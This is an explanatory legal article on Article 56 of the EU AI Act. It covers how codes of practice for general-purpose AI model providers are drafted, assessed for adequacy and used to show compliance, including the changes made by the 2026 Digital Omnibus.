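# Article 56 of the EU AI Act: how codes of practice are made, assessed and used to show compliance

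## The duties, the institutions and the place of codes in the AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many different systems. The best-known examples are the large language models behind chatbots. Chapter V sets out the duties of companies that bring such models to the EU market, but only in broad terms. A code of practice under Article 56 adds the detail. It is a voluntary set of commitments and measures that a company can follow to show that it meets its duties. One such code exists, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. The OECD's *EU General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice* (2026) classes it as a "co-regulatory instrument", meaning that public authorities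 and private parties make the rules together.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced paragraph 6 of Article 56 when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. This removed the Commission's power to approve a code by a binding act and give it "general validity" within the EU. Much of what lawyers and officials wrote about Article 56 before that date therefore describes a procedure that no longer exists.

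### Who owes which duties

The Omnibus did not amend Articles 51 to 55, so the duties are worded the same in the 2024 version and the current one. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out the current version in full. The duties fall on the provider, meaning the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. They apply wherever the provider is based and whether or not it charges for the model.

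| Provision | Duty | Who owes it |
|---|---|---|
| Article 53(1)(a) | Draw up technical documentation on the model, its training, its testing and the results of its evaluation; keep it up to date; give it to the authorities on request | All providers, except of open-source models without systemic risk |
| Article 53(1)(b) | Give companies that build the model into their own AI systems enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties | All providers, with the same exception |
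| Article 53(1)(c) | Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | All providers |
| Article 53(1)(d) | Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training | All providers |
| Article 55(1)(a) | Evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it fail or misbehave) | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| Article 55(1)(b) | Assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level | Providers of models with systemic risk |
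| Article 55(1)(c) | Track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| Article 55(1)(d) | Ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | Providers of models with systemic risk |

The open-source exception applies only if the licence allows anyone to access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider publishes the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) and information on its architecture and use. Even then, the copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory. The copyright policy must in particular provide for finding and respecting the opt-outs that rights holders can use under the 2019 Copyright Directive to exclude their works from text and data mining.

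A model counts as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have them once the total computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk, and the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

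Several of these duties depend on how one interprets words such as "adequate", "sufficiently detailed" and "state of the art". For example, a provider can't tell from Article 55(1)(d) alone how well it must protect its model weights from theft. Further instruments exist because the duties leave such questions open.

### When the duties bind

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) summarises this as enforcement after one year for new models and after two for existing ones. The Omnibus did not change these three dates, although it postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk AI systems (systems in sensitive uses, such as recruitment or medical devices)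 to December 2027 and August 2028.

In August 2026 the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that the Commission had used its new enforcement powers for the first time. The Commission demanded information from leading AI developers on cybersecurity, safety and respect for copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026).

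### The Commission, the AI Office and the AI Board

The European Commission has exclusive competence to supervise general-purpose models under Article 88 of the Act, as the European Parliament and Council restated in recital 31 of the Omnibus. National authorities can request a provider's technical documentation, and the provider must cooperate with them, but these authorities do not enforce Chapter V themselves.

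The AI Office, which the Commission set up in January 2024, does this work within the Commission. Most of Article 56 assigns tasks to "the AI Office", but under Article 3(47) every reference to the AI Office in the Act means the Commission. The Member States take part in applying the Act through a separate body, the AI Board. Under the old Article 56(6), the Board and the AI Office shared the task of assessing whether a code is adequate. Since 27 July 2026, the Commission makes that assessment and must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion.

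### Four instruments, from weakest to strongest

Guidelines carry the least legal force. The Commission uses them to explain how it interprets the Act and intends to apply it. In July 2025, for example, it issued guidelines on which models and providers Chapter V covers. Guidelines do not bind providers or the Court of Justice, whose interpretation of EU law is final. They matter in practice because the Commission, which writes them, is also the supervisor.

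A code of practice carries somewhat more legal weight, because Articles 53(4) and 55(2) of the Act let providers rely on one to demonstrate compliance. However, the European Parliament and Council wrote in recital 41 of the Omnibus that codes "have limited legal effect" and do not grant a presumption of conformity. They gave this as the reason a code needs no approval by implementing act.

The presumption of conformity comes from following a harmonised standard, a technical standard that a European standards body (CEN, CENELEC or ETSI) writes at the Commission's request. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, the Commission explained that it reviews the finished standard and, if the review is positive, adopts a decision to publish the standard's reference in the Official Journal. From then on, the law presumes that whoever follows the standard meets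 the duties it covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, public authorities then bear the burden of disproving conformity. Standards and codes are both voluntary, but a provider that follows a code still has to show its compliance and can use the code as evidence.

Only an implementing act binds all providers, whether or not they choose to follow it. An implementing act is a Commission measure for applying an EU law uniformly, adopted after a committee of Member States has voted on the draft. Until 27 July 2026, Article 56 allowed the Commission to use implementing acts to approve a code or to replace one. Now the Commission may only replace one, by laying down common rules under paragraph 9 if a code is not finished or proves inadequate.

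All providers must use the AI Office's template for the training summary required by Article 53(1)(d), even if they have signed a code. Article 50(7) also provides for codes on marking AI-generated content. One of these, which is unrelated to the duties in Chapter V, appeared in June 2026. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* opens it to companies that provide or use generative AI systems.

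### A stopgap with no successor in sight

Articles 53(4) and 55(2) let providers rely on a code only "until a harmonised standard is published", so the legislators meant codes to be an interim measure. The think tank interface explains that codes were chosen for speed, because standards bodies can take years, whereas the first code took eleven months. It also describes the code as "more or less a manual for compliance".

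Nothing in the Act prevents the Commission from requesting a harmonised standard to succeed the code, since Article 40 covers standards for general-purpose models as well as for high-risk systems (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). Yet the ten areas in which the Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC for standards, among them risk management, human oversight and data quality, all concern high-risk systems, and the Commission still described the work in those terms in May 2026. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reported that the Commission is deliberately waiting so that it can test the code first, and that companies might have to do without a standard until at least 2030. In July 2026 the legislators amended Article 40 to add a new duty to request standards, but only for the high-risk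 rules in Chapter III. No request for general-purpose models had become public by December 2026, and all the public evidence suggests that the Commission has not made one.

Even a prompt request for standards would take years to produce them. European standards take six years on average, which the Commission proposes to cut to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Counting from December 2026, standards would be ready at the end of 2032 at the present pace, or at the end of 2030 at the proposed one. The standards for high-risk systems give little reason to expect faster work, since their drafting is behind schedule, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting*. CEN and CENELEC adopted one of them, on quality management, on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted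 standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026), but the Commission's review and the reference in the Official Journal come after adoption. The legislators gave the missing standards as one of their reasons for postponing the rules for high-risk systems. The rules for general-purpose models apply on time, with the code serving in place of standards, probably into the next decade.

### Where codes came from

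Codes of practice arrived late in the making of the Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 pushed both legislators, the Parliament and the Council of Member States' governments, to add some, but neither included codes of practice in its position. The Council wanted to extend the high-risk requirements to "general purpose AI systems" once the Commission had adopted an implementing act for the purpose. The Parliament wanted to write specific requirements for "foundation models" into the Act itself, and wanted the AI Office to hold a regular dialogue with their developers about compliance and good practice.

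Codes of practice were added to the Act during the trilogue, the closed final negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission, which left no public record. The most likely source is an informal paper of November 2023 in which the governments of France, Germany and Italy objected to subjecting foundation models to "un-tested norms". They asked for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", together with compulsory model cards (short public descriptions of a model), and expected European standards to follow later. The paper's link to Article 56 is inferred from its timing and its resemblance to the article.

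If the inference is right, the three governments got codes into the Act, but not as the replacement for statutory duties that they had proposed. The Act imposes statutory duties, and a code is one way for a provider to show that it meets them. The paradox in "mandatory self-regulation" partly survives, because signing a code is voluntary but a provider that follows neither a code nor a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission.

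The negotiators had few models for the AI Act's codes of practice. EU data protection law and the Digital Services Act provide for codes of conduct, which the companies concerned and their associations write. The only earlier "code of practice" in the operative part of an EU legal act concerned official statistics.

### Article 56, paragraph by paragraph

Only paragraph 6 differs from the 2024 version, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 56* gives the paragraph's new and repealed wording. The nine paragraphs, as they have stood since 27 July 2026, provide as follows.

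1. The AI Office encourages and facilitates codes of practice at EU level, taking international approaches into account.
2. The AI Office and the AI Board aim for codes to cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55, including up-to-date documentation, the detail of the training summary, and the identification, assessment and management of systemic risks.
3. The AI Office may invite providers and national authorities to take part in the drafting; civil society, industry, academia and independent experts may support it.
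4. The AI Office and the Board aim for codes to state clear objectives, to contain commitments or measures that achieve them, and to take account of everyone with an interest, including the people whom AI affects.
5. The AI Office aims for participants to report regularly on what they have done and with what result, with lighter expectations for smaller companies.
6. The Commission and the Board monitor whether codes achieve their objectives; the Commission, taking utmost account of the Board's opinion, assesses whether they cover Articles 53 and 55 and publishes its assessment.
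7. The AI Office may invite all providers to adhere; those whose models present no systemic risk may limit themselves to the Article 53 duties.
8. The AI Office encourages the review and adaptation of codes, especially as standards emerge.
9. Codes had to be ready by 2 May 2025; if a code could not be finalised by 2 August 2025, or is found inadequate, the Commission may adopt common rules by implementing act.

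The verbs in this list are weaker than one might expect of a regulation. Paragraphs 2, 4 and 5 oblige the AI Office only to "aim to ensure" a result, which leaves it considerable discretion. For example, paragraph 2 names the level of detail in the training summary as a matter for codes, but the first code does not cover it because the AI Office settled this in its own template.

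## Drawing up a code and judging whether it is adequate

Article 56 lists who may take part in drawing up a code and what the code should contain, but it has no rules on who writes the text, how participants settle disagreements or who adopts the result. The AI Office had to design a procedure for the first code, and it later reused the approach for the code on labelling AI-generated content.

Under paragraph 3, providers and national authorities may "participate in the drawing-up" of a code, while civil society, academia and independent experts may only "support the process". Under paragraph 4, a code needs key performance indicators (measurable signs of whether a commitment works) only "as appropriate". If a code has indicators, participants should report their results against them.

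### From the call for participants to the final text

The AI Office published its call for participants on 30 July 2024, two days before the Act entered into force. At the same time, it opened a public consultation on transparency and copyright, systemic risk, and how to review and monitor the code. The consultation closed on 18 September with 427 responses, and nearly 1,000 people attended the opening plenary online on 30 September. The process was hurried because the legislators had allowed only nine months, until 2 May 2025, for the code to be ready.

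Providers had to show existing or planned operations in the EU to take part. Civil society organisations needed a presence in the EU and a legitimate interest, while academics and other experts needed only relevant expertise. The AI Office set up four working groups. One covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered identifying and assessing systemic risk, mitigating it by technical means, and governing it within the company. In each drafting round, participants could comment during the meetings or in writing within two weeks, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

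| Version | Date | Form |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 36 pages of measures and sub-measures |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 66 pages of commitments, measures and key performance indicators |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | Four documents with 18 commitments |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | Three chapters with 12 commitments and no key performance indicators |

The drafters called their first version "light in detail" when the European Commission published it, and they added open questions to guide feedback. Later versions were more specific, but their parts became less consistent with each other. Two law professors wrote the copyright part in dense legal language. The transparency part gained a form for documenting models, and the safety part ran to 61 pages with drawings and a glossary. The AI Office had planned to appoint one chair to keep the groups' texts consistent,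 but it never did. The final code has three separately written chapters, and the Commission has since let companies sign some without the others.

The European Commission says that more than 1,400 participants sent in over 1,600 written submissions and that the organisers held 40 workshops. The final text came almost ten weeks late, but this had no legal consequence because the drafters still finished before 2 August 2025, when the Commission could have set common rules instead.

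### How far "facilitating" went

The AI Office chose the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs from independent experts who had applied. They were unpaid, and most held posts outside the EU, for example at Stanford, Oxford or Montréal. They led the discussions, assessed the submissions and wrote every version of the text. This was a larger role than the Act describes. Article 56 mentions independent experts only among those who may support the process, and in recital 116 the legislators expected the AI Office only to consult them. One of the chairs, who co-chaired the copyright work and has since published an account of the process, knows of no other EU instrument below the level of legislation that outside experts drafted in this way.

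The AI Office also wrote the consultation questions, set the timetable, published the drafts and gave the chairs legal advice, sometimes together with the Commission's copyright unit. In the second draft, it inserted a box pointing out that the Act already defines systemic risk and that the drafters' thoughts on the term might belong in the AI Office's guidelines instead. The Commission called the AI Office's role "pivotal", but the chairs did not always write what the Commission wanted.

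The AI Office intervened most strongly when it kept the training summary out of the code and wrote the summary's template itself. It presented its preliminary ideas to the code's participants once and gave them until 31 January 2025 to comment. Article 53(1)(d) provides a basis for this choice because it requires the summary to follow a template from the AI Office. But the participants had less influence over the template, which binds every provider, than over the code, which is voluntary.

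The Member States had little influence over either text. The AI Board first met on 10 September 2024, when the consultation was almost over, and no national authority was operational before the drafting ended. In March 2025 several Board members asked for more consultation of Member States and longer consultation periods, according to the minutes in the European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025). The AI Office scheduled a briefing for them on the third draft for 3 April, four days after the consultation on that draft had ended, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. The European Parliament was better placed, although Article 56 does not mention it, because the AI Office and the chairs consulted it in every round.

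### The providers' access to the drafters

Critics objected that providers had privileged access to the people writing the rules. The chairs held workshops for providers in every round, starting on 23 October 2024. Most other participants met the chairs in large plenary sessions where only a few could speak, although the chairs were free to meet anyone who asked.

The co-chair of the copyright work defends the workshops by arguing that paragraph 3 gives providers a stronger role than civil society. Providers are also the only ones who owe the duties and can sign the code, and they know the technology best. These are good reasons for hearing providers separately, but weaker ones for giving everyone else so little time with the chairs, because under paragraph 4 codes should also take "due account" of all interested parties.

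It is harder to establish whether the access changed the text. In its comment on the third draft, the law firm Slaughter and May noted that several large providers had said they would not sign the previous version. The Disruptive Competition Project's *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, an industry lobby's commentary, criticised the third draft too, warning of "regulatory overreach" that would put signatories at a disadvantage.

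Some later changes did suit the providers. The drafters removed the key performance indicators and replaced the whistleblower provisions of earlier drafts with a reference to the existing EU directive. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) points out that this directive probably doesn't protect employees outside the EU, such as those in the United States. The fall from 18 commitments to 12 is weaker evidence that the changes suited providers, since drafters can merge commitments without weakening them.

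This doesn't prove that the workshops caused the changes. A voluntary code is of little use if the main providers refuse to sign it, so their objections would have mattered in any setting. The separate workshops are defensible under the Act, but secrecy prevents outsiders from checking what they led to or who asked for which change. The chairs signed declarations that forbid them to disclose details of the drafting until 10 July 2030 without the AI Office's written approval, and this also applies to the copyright co-chair's account.

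### Who answers for the text

A second criticism is that nobody is accountable for the result. The chairs wrote the code, the providers decided whether to sign it, and the Commission and the Board judged it. No one controlled all of these steps, and there was no formal vote on the text. If a measure proves too weak or too strict, everyone involved can blame the others. In *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the European Commission announced that it had "received" the final version from 13 independent experts. That is accurate, but it makes the code sound like the work of an outside body, when the Commission's own AI Office had appointed the experts and advised them throughout.

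The usual reply is that broad support gives the code legitimacy of its own. Soder and Prović compare the process favourably with that of standards bodies, which usually allow limited public input and whose participation fees can keep smaller organisations out. They also warn of tokenism, in which organisers include stakeholders only for show. However, the head of a CEN or CENELEC working group must seek consensus, whereas the chairs of the code could adopt rules that most participants rejected, and they did. This probably helped them finish in time, but wide participation is not enough to establish the code's legitimacy when participants could not block the text.

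A better reply is that the Act makes public authorities responsible for the last step, when they assess the code and publish their finding. The strength of this reply depends on how demanding the assessment is.

### What the adequacy assessment compares

Both the old and the new Article 56(6) call for an assessment of whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, so the assessor compares the code's commitments with those obligations. For example, the duty to respect rights holders' opt-outs corresponds to one of the five measures in the code's copyright chapter, under which providers identify and comply with opt-outs when crawling the web (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025). The Act does not define "adequate", and a code could "cover" every duty while requiring little of providers under each one.

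In its opinion of 1 August 2025, C(2025) 5361, the Commission concluded that the code "adequately covers" both articles, according to *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*, a summary by the civil-society project CADE. Digital Policy Alert reports that the Commission matched the twelve commitments to the duties on documentation, model evaluation, serious incidents and cybersecurity. The Commission also considered the points in paragraphs 4 and 5. It found that the code states clear objectives and counted the model documentation form and the appendices on risk among the code's practical tools.

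The Commission acknowledged that the code has no formal key performance indicators but judged its reporting commitments, especially those on systemic risk, adequate for the time being. The words "as appropriate" in paragraph 4 allow this omission. But reports in which each company describes its own measures are harder to compare than results against a common indicator, so the code will be harder to evaluate later.

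The Board published a separate assessment and reached the same conclusion, according to the European Commission. The Commission then treated the code as one that providers could rely on, although the Act uses the term "approved" code.

All this happened within 22 days of the code's publication and one day before the duties began to apply. A negative finding would have left providers with duties but no code, and the Commission would still have had to write common rules. The AI Office would also have been rejecting a text it had advised on for months. A negative finding was therefore unlikely. The assessment is good evidence that the code covers every major duty, but much weaker evidence that its measures are strict enough.

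### From two assessors to one

When the AI Office and the Board made the assessment jointly, Article 56 had no rule for disagreements between them. The European Parliament and Council resolved this in the Omnibus by leaving the decision to the Commission. The Commission must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, which means it must take the opinion seriously but may depart from it. Paragraph 6 doesn't expressly require the Commission to explain a departure.

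The change would have made no difference in 2025, when the Commission and the Board agreed. It could matter if the Member States' representatives on the Board found a future code too weak. Under the old text the Board could have refused to join a positive assessment, whereas now it can only advise against one. The change makes it clearer who is accountable for a code, since the Commission alone now decides whether it is adequate. But the Commission also appoints the drafters, advises them and enforces the duties, and the Board was the only other body with a formal say in the assessment.

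The Commission found the code on labelling AI-generated content adequate on 8 July 2026, just before the change, and the Board did the same on 9 July, about four weeks after the code was published, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board adopted Code of Practice*. As with the first code, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, as the law firm Reed Smith (2026) notes. However, the amended Article 50(7) now sets a more demanding test for such codes, which is whether adherence is "adequate to ensure compliance".

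### Monitoring and revision

After a positive assessment, the Commission and the Board must still monitor the code, a task they continue to share under the Omnibus. Without key performance indicators, they depend largely on what signatories report. The safety chapter requires reports on each model with systemic risk and on serious incidents. Soder and Prović expect these reports to give regulators a first empirical record of how the leading AI companies manage risk. The Commission and the Board will have less information on the transparency and copyright chapters, since the reporting commitments mostly concern systemic risk.

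Paragraph 8, on the review of codes, sets no deadline or procedure, but the Commission has said that the AI Office will review the code at least every two years. If the two years run from the code's publication, the first review is due by July 2027. The Office may facilitate an earlier update if the technology or the risks change, or if experience with the rules shows that one is needed.

AI can change a great deal in two years. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) therefore aimed to be "future-proof" and suit the next generation of models, but it also recommended regular reviews. Within a week of the code's publication, Soder and Prović listed an updating mechanism among the AI Office's main tasks. The Commission has said only that the AI Office may propose a streamlined process.

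No revision had become public by December 2026. The Commission's questions and answers on the code, last updated on 20 July 2026, mention none, and the AI Board's list of endorsed documents still contains only the assessment of August 2025. If the AI Office does start a revision, it will again have to decide who writes it, because Article 56 still does not specify this, as was the case in 2024. The new version would presumably need its own adequacy assessment, which the Commission would make under the amended paragraph 6.

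## Implementing acts: approval until July 2026, and common rules if a code fails

An adequacy assessment does not oblige providers to do anything. To take a stronger measure under Article 56, the Commission must adopt an implementing act. Until July 2026 it could use one to approve a code, but it never did. It can still use one to set common rules.

### How Member States vote on a draft

Article 98(2) of the AI Act refers to the "examination procedure" in Article 5 of Regulation (EU) No 182/2011, the EU's general law on how Member States control the Commission's implementing powers. The Commission writes a draft and sends it to a committee with a representative from each Member State, normally at least 14 days before the committee meets. A Commission official chairs the meeting but has no vote. Members can propose amendments until the committee gives its opinion.

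The committee gives a positive or negative opinion only if a qualified majority supports it. A qualified majority is at least 15 of the 27 Member States, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

| Outcome | What follows |
|---|---|
| Positive opinion (a qualified majority in favour) | The Commission must adopt the draft. |
| Negative opinion (a qualified majority against) | The Commission may not adopt the draft. It can submit an amended version within two months or go to an appeal committee within one month. |
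| No opinion (no qualified majority either way) | The Commission may adopt the draft, unless a simple majority of Member States (14) opposes it or it concerns certain sensitive subjects, including the protection of human health or safety. In those cases the Commission can again amend or appeal. |

The appeal committee also consists of Member State representatives and votes by the same majority. If it too gives no opinion, the Commission may adopt the draft, but a negative opinion is final. The European Parliament has no vote, but it can object that a draft exceeds the Commission's powers. The Commission must then review the draft but may keep it.

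If the Commission proposed common rules on reporting serious incidents and only France, Germany and Italy voted against, the draft would still receive a positive opinion. These three countries have about 47% of the EU's population, so the other 24 fall well short of the usual 65% threshold, but Article 16(4) of the Treaty on European Union requires at least four states to block a qualified majority. If a fourth state joined them, even one as small as Malta, there would be neither a positive opinion nor a negative one, because a negative opinion needs at least 15 states voting against. The Commission could then still adopt the rules.

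The exception for health and safety might prevent this. The Act defines systemic risk partly by its effects on public health and safety, so one could argue that rules on managing such risks concern the protection of human health or safety. If so, the Commission could not adopt them without a positive opinion unless it went to the appeal committee. Rules on copyright policies would not raise this problem.

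### The dispute over "approved" codes

Under the second subparagraph of the old Article 56(6), the Commission could "approve" a code by this procedure and "give it a general validity within the Union". Lawyers disagreed about whether providers could rely on a code that the Commission had not approved in this way.

The dispute arose from the wording of Articles 53(4) and 55(2), which is the same in the 2024 version and the current one. The first sentence of each lets providers rely on "codes of practice within the meaning of Article 56". The last sentence requires providers that follow neither an "approved code of practice" nor a harmonised standard to demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance. The Commission had assessed the 2025 code as adequate but had adopted no implementing act. If only an implementing act could approve a code, even signatories might have had to demonstrate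 alternative means.

The Act's wording better supported the strict reading, that approval required an implementing act. Article 56 used the verb "approve" only for the implementing act, and the legislators called the other step an assessment of adequacy. Recital 117 likewise linked approval to implementing acts. Readers would normally expect a word to have the same meaning in neighbouring articles of a law.

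The Commission took the broader view in its July 2025 guidelines, treating a positive adequacy assessment as enough. Alexander Peukert, the law professor who co-chaired the drafting of the code's copyright chapter, agrees. This view has textual support too. The sentence that lets providers rely on codes does not contain the word "approved", and the old paragraph 6 said only that the Commission "may" adopt an implementing act, so it was never obliged to do so.

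The broader view also better explains how the parts of Article 56 fit together. The Commission may lay down common rules only if a code is unfinished or inadequate. On the strict reading, if the Commission chose not to approve a finished and adequate code, providers could not rely on it and the Commission could not replace it with common rules. The legislators probably did not want that, since they meant codes to be ready before the duties began to apply.

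### Codes of conduct in two other EU laws

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) separates approving a code from giving it general validity, two steps that the old Article 56(6) combined. Under Article 40 of the GDPR, a national data protection authority approves a code of conduct, after an opinion from the European Data Protection Board if the code concerns several Member States. The Commission may then decide, by implementing act, that the approved code has general validity within the Union. Even without that decision, a company can use its adherence to an approved code as evidence of compliance.

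This supports the broader view, because it shows that a code can be "approved" without an implementing act. But the GDPR specifies which authority approves a code and requires it to do so. The only approver named in the AI Act was the Commission, acting by implementing act. On wording alone, the comparison therefore favours the strict reading.

Under Article 45 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission and a board of national authorities assess whether a code of conduct meets its aims, monitor the results and publish their conclusions. The Act has no approval step. The first subparagraph of the old Article 56(6) closely resembled Article 45, and the second resembled the GDPR's rule on general validity. The legislators seem to have combined the two models without deciding which one Articles 53(4) and 55(2) referred to.

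### What general validity would have changed

Peukert also argues that general validity would have made the code the only accepted route to compliance. This argument has some merit, because implementing acts are binding, and if providers could already rely on an assessed code, general validity must have added something more. Under the GDPR, general validity allows companies outside the EU to use a code as a safeguard for receiving personal data, but the AI Act has no equivalent use for it.

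However, the last sentences of Articles 53(4) and 55(2) let companies that do not adhere to an approved code show compliance by alternative means. These sentences would have made little sense if approval had ruled out such means. In recital 117, the legislators also expected that providers that "choose not to rely" on codes or standards could use alternative means.

Peukert's interpretation would also have made the limits on common rules pointless. The Commission can impose common rules only if a code has failed, but under that interpretation it could have bound every provider by approving a successful code. General validity more likely meant that the Commission and national authorities throughout the EU had to accept the code as a suitable means of compliance, while providers could still choose another.

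### How the legislators removed the power

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed to give up the power. In the explanatory memorandum to its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), it described its amendments as technical and saw no need for an impact assessment. Its only reason was the general one that the EU should adopt harmonised conditions "only where strictly necessary". The proposal would also abolish a compulsory template for monitoring high-risk systems, which the Commission said would give providers more flexibility, but it named no specific benefit for the change to codes of practice.

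The proposal also contained a drafting mistake, because it replaced only the first subparagraph of Article 56(6), while the power to approve was in the second. If the legislators had adopted it unchanged, the power would have survived, contrary to the memorandum. The Council of the EU's *Second Presidency compromise text* (2026), dated 12 February, fixed this by replacing the whole paragraph.

Twenty-one Member States commented on that text, but only France objected to the change in Article 56(6). In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), France expressed a "strong reservation" and asked for the amendment to be deleted. It argued that codes would have a large impact in many fields and that only implementing acts gave Member States "effective control" over them. In its view, consulting the AI Board did not offer the same legal certainty or oversight.

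France was right that Member States were losing a vote, but the vote mattered less than France's comments suggest. The Commission decided whether to propose an approval at all, and it never proposed one for the 2025 code. France also argued that Member States bear most of the operational and budgetary consequences of such decisions. This is a fair point about codes on marking AI-generated content, where national authorities do much of the enforcement, but a weak one about codes for general-purpose models, which the Commission alone supervises.

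The Council did not restore the power, but it added a fuller justification. The Council of the EU's *Third Presidency compromise text* (2026), dated 5 March, a week after the deadline for comments, added two sentences. One gave the reason now in recital 41, that codes have limited legal effect. The other stated that providers should be able to rely on codes "assessed as adequate". The timing suggests a response to France, although the document does not mention the French objection.

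The Council adopted its negotiating mandate on 13 March and Parliament its position on 26 March (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Parliament's position kept the shift away from implementing acts, according to *Projects & Resources* by the European Outdoor Group, a trade association. The two institutions reached a provisional agreement on 7 May, and Parliament approved the package on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe, *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*). The package also postponed the high-risk rules and banned "nudification" systems, so the vote is weak evidence of what members thought of codes of practice.

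### What "approved" means now

The legislators removed the only procedure that the Act called approval but left the word "approved" in Articles 53(4) and 55(2). On the strict reading, no code could now be approved, so every signatory would have to demonstrate alternative means of compliance and the reference to approved codes would have no effect. Courts usually avoid interpretations that leave part of a law without effect, so the change strongly favours the view that an adequacy assessment is enough.

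The two sentences that the Council added in March support this view. The European Parliament and Council kept them in recital 41 of the final text. But recitals only help to interpret a law and cannot override its articles. Recital 41 also cites Article 54(2), which concerns providers' authorised representatives, evidently in error for Article 55(2). The error was in the March text, and nobody corrected it before publication.

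The recital confirms that providers can rely on a code assessed as adequate, but it does not call such a code "approved", and only adherence to an approved code expressly exempts a provider from demonstrating alternative means. The legislators could have closed this gap by replacing "approved" with "assessed as adequate" in both articles. The practical risk to signatories is small, because the Commission enforces the duties and has held the broader view since 2025, but only the Court of Justice can settle the question definitively.

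### Common rules under Article 56(9)

The Omnibus left paragraph 9 unchanged. It allows the Commission to adopt common rules if a code "cannot be finalised" by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate after an assessment under paragraph 6. The word "may" leaves the choice to the Commission. If the AI Office found a code inadequate, the Commission could also ask for a better one, or leave each provider to show compliance by its own means in the meantime.

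Common rules would govern how providers carry out their duties under Articles 53 and 55, including the matters that paragraph 2 lists for codes. The Commission could specify, for example, how often providers must update their documentation, which evaluations they must run or what an incident report must contain. It could not create new duties, because an implementing act may only add detail to the law it implements. A requirement to obtain a licence before releasing a model would need new legislation.

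Unlike a code, common rules would bind every provider that has the duty they cover. A company could not avoid them by declining to sign or by proposing its own method. For example, providers of open-source models without systemic risk would have to follow rules on copyright policies, but not rules on technical documentation, because they are exempt from the documentation duty.

The Commission has not adopted any common rules. So far it has had no legal basis to do so, because the drafters finished the code in time and the Commission found it adequate.

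### Does the power still exist?

It is less clear whether the Commission could use paragraph 9 if it found a code inadequate today. Recital 117 suggests that it could not. The recital describes common rules as an option if a code is unfinished or inadequate "by the time this Regulation becomes applicable", which puts a time limit on both conditions.

The wording of the article suggests otherwise. The date appears in the clause about finishing a code, while the clause about inadequacy begins with its own "if" and has no date. If the article and the recital conflict, the article prevails. This interpretation also fits the rest of Article 56 better. The Commission must keep monitoring codes and encourage their revision, so it would be odd if the Commission could no longer act when a code became outdated. The power therefore probably covers a code that the Commission finds inadequate after the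 date.

The power still has gaps. If work on a revised code began in 2027 and the participants failed to finish it, the Commission could not rely on the first condition, because its deadline passed in 2025. It would have to find the existing code inadequate before it could set common rules. Poor monitoring results might not be enough, because the assessment concerns whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55. A code can cover them all even if its signatories apply it badly.

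The fallback for codes on marking AI-generated content is simpler. Under the new Article 50(7), the Commission may adopt common rules whenever it "deems the code of practice to be inadequate", with no deadline. The Omnibus also made the assessment compulsory, whereas the Commission's proposal had made it optional. The contrast with Article 56(9), which keeps its older date, is weak evidence that the legislators meant to limit that power in time, because they rewrote Article 50(7) to remove its approval power and left Article 56(9) alone.

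### Did the threat of common rules work?

The Commission never used its power to set common rules, but the prospect of binding rules, written by the Commission and put to a vote of Member States, may have led providers to help complete the code. The timing is consistent with this, since the drafters finished about three weeks before the Commission could have stepped in. But the providers' duties began to apply on the same day that the Commission could first have done so, which gave them a reason to want a code by then anyway.

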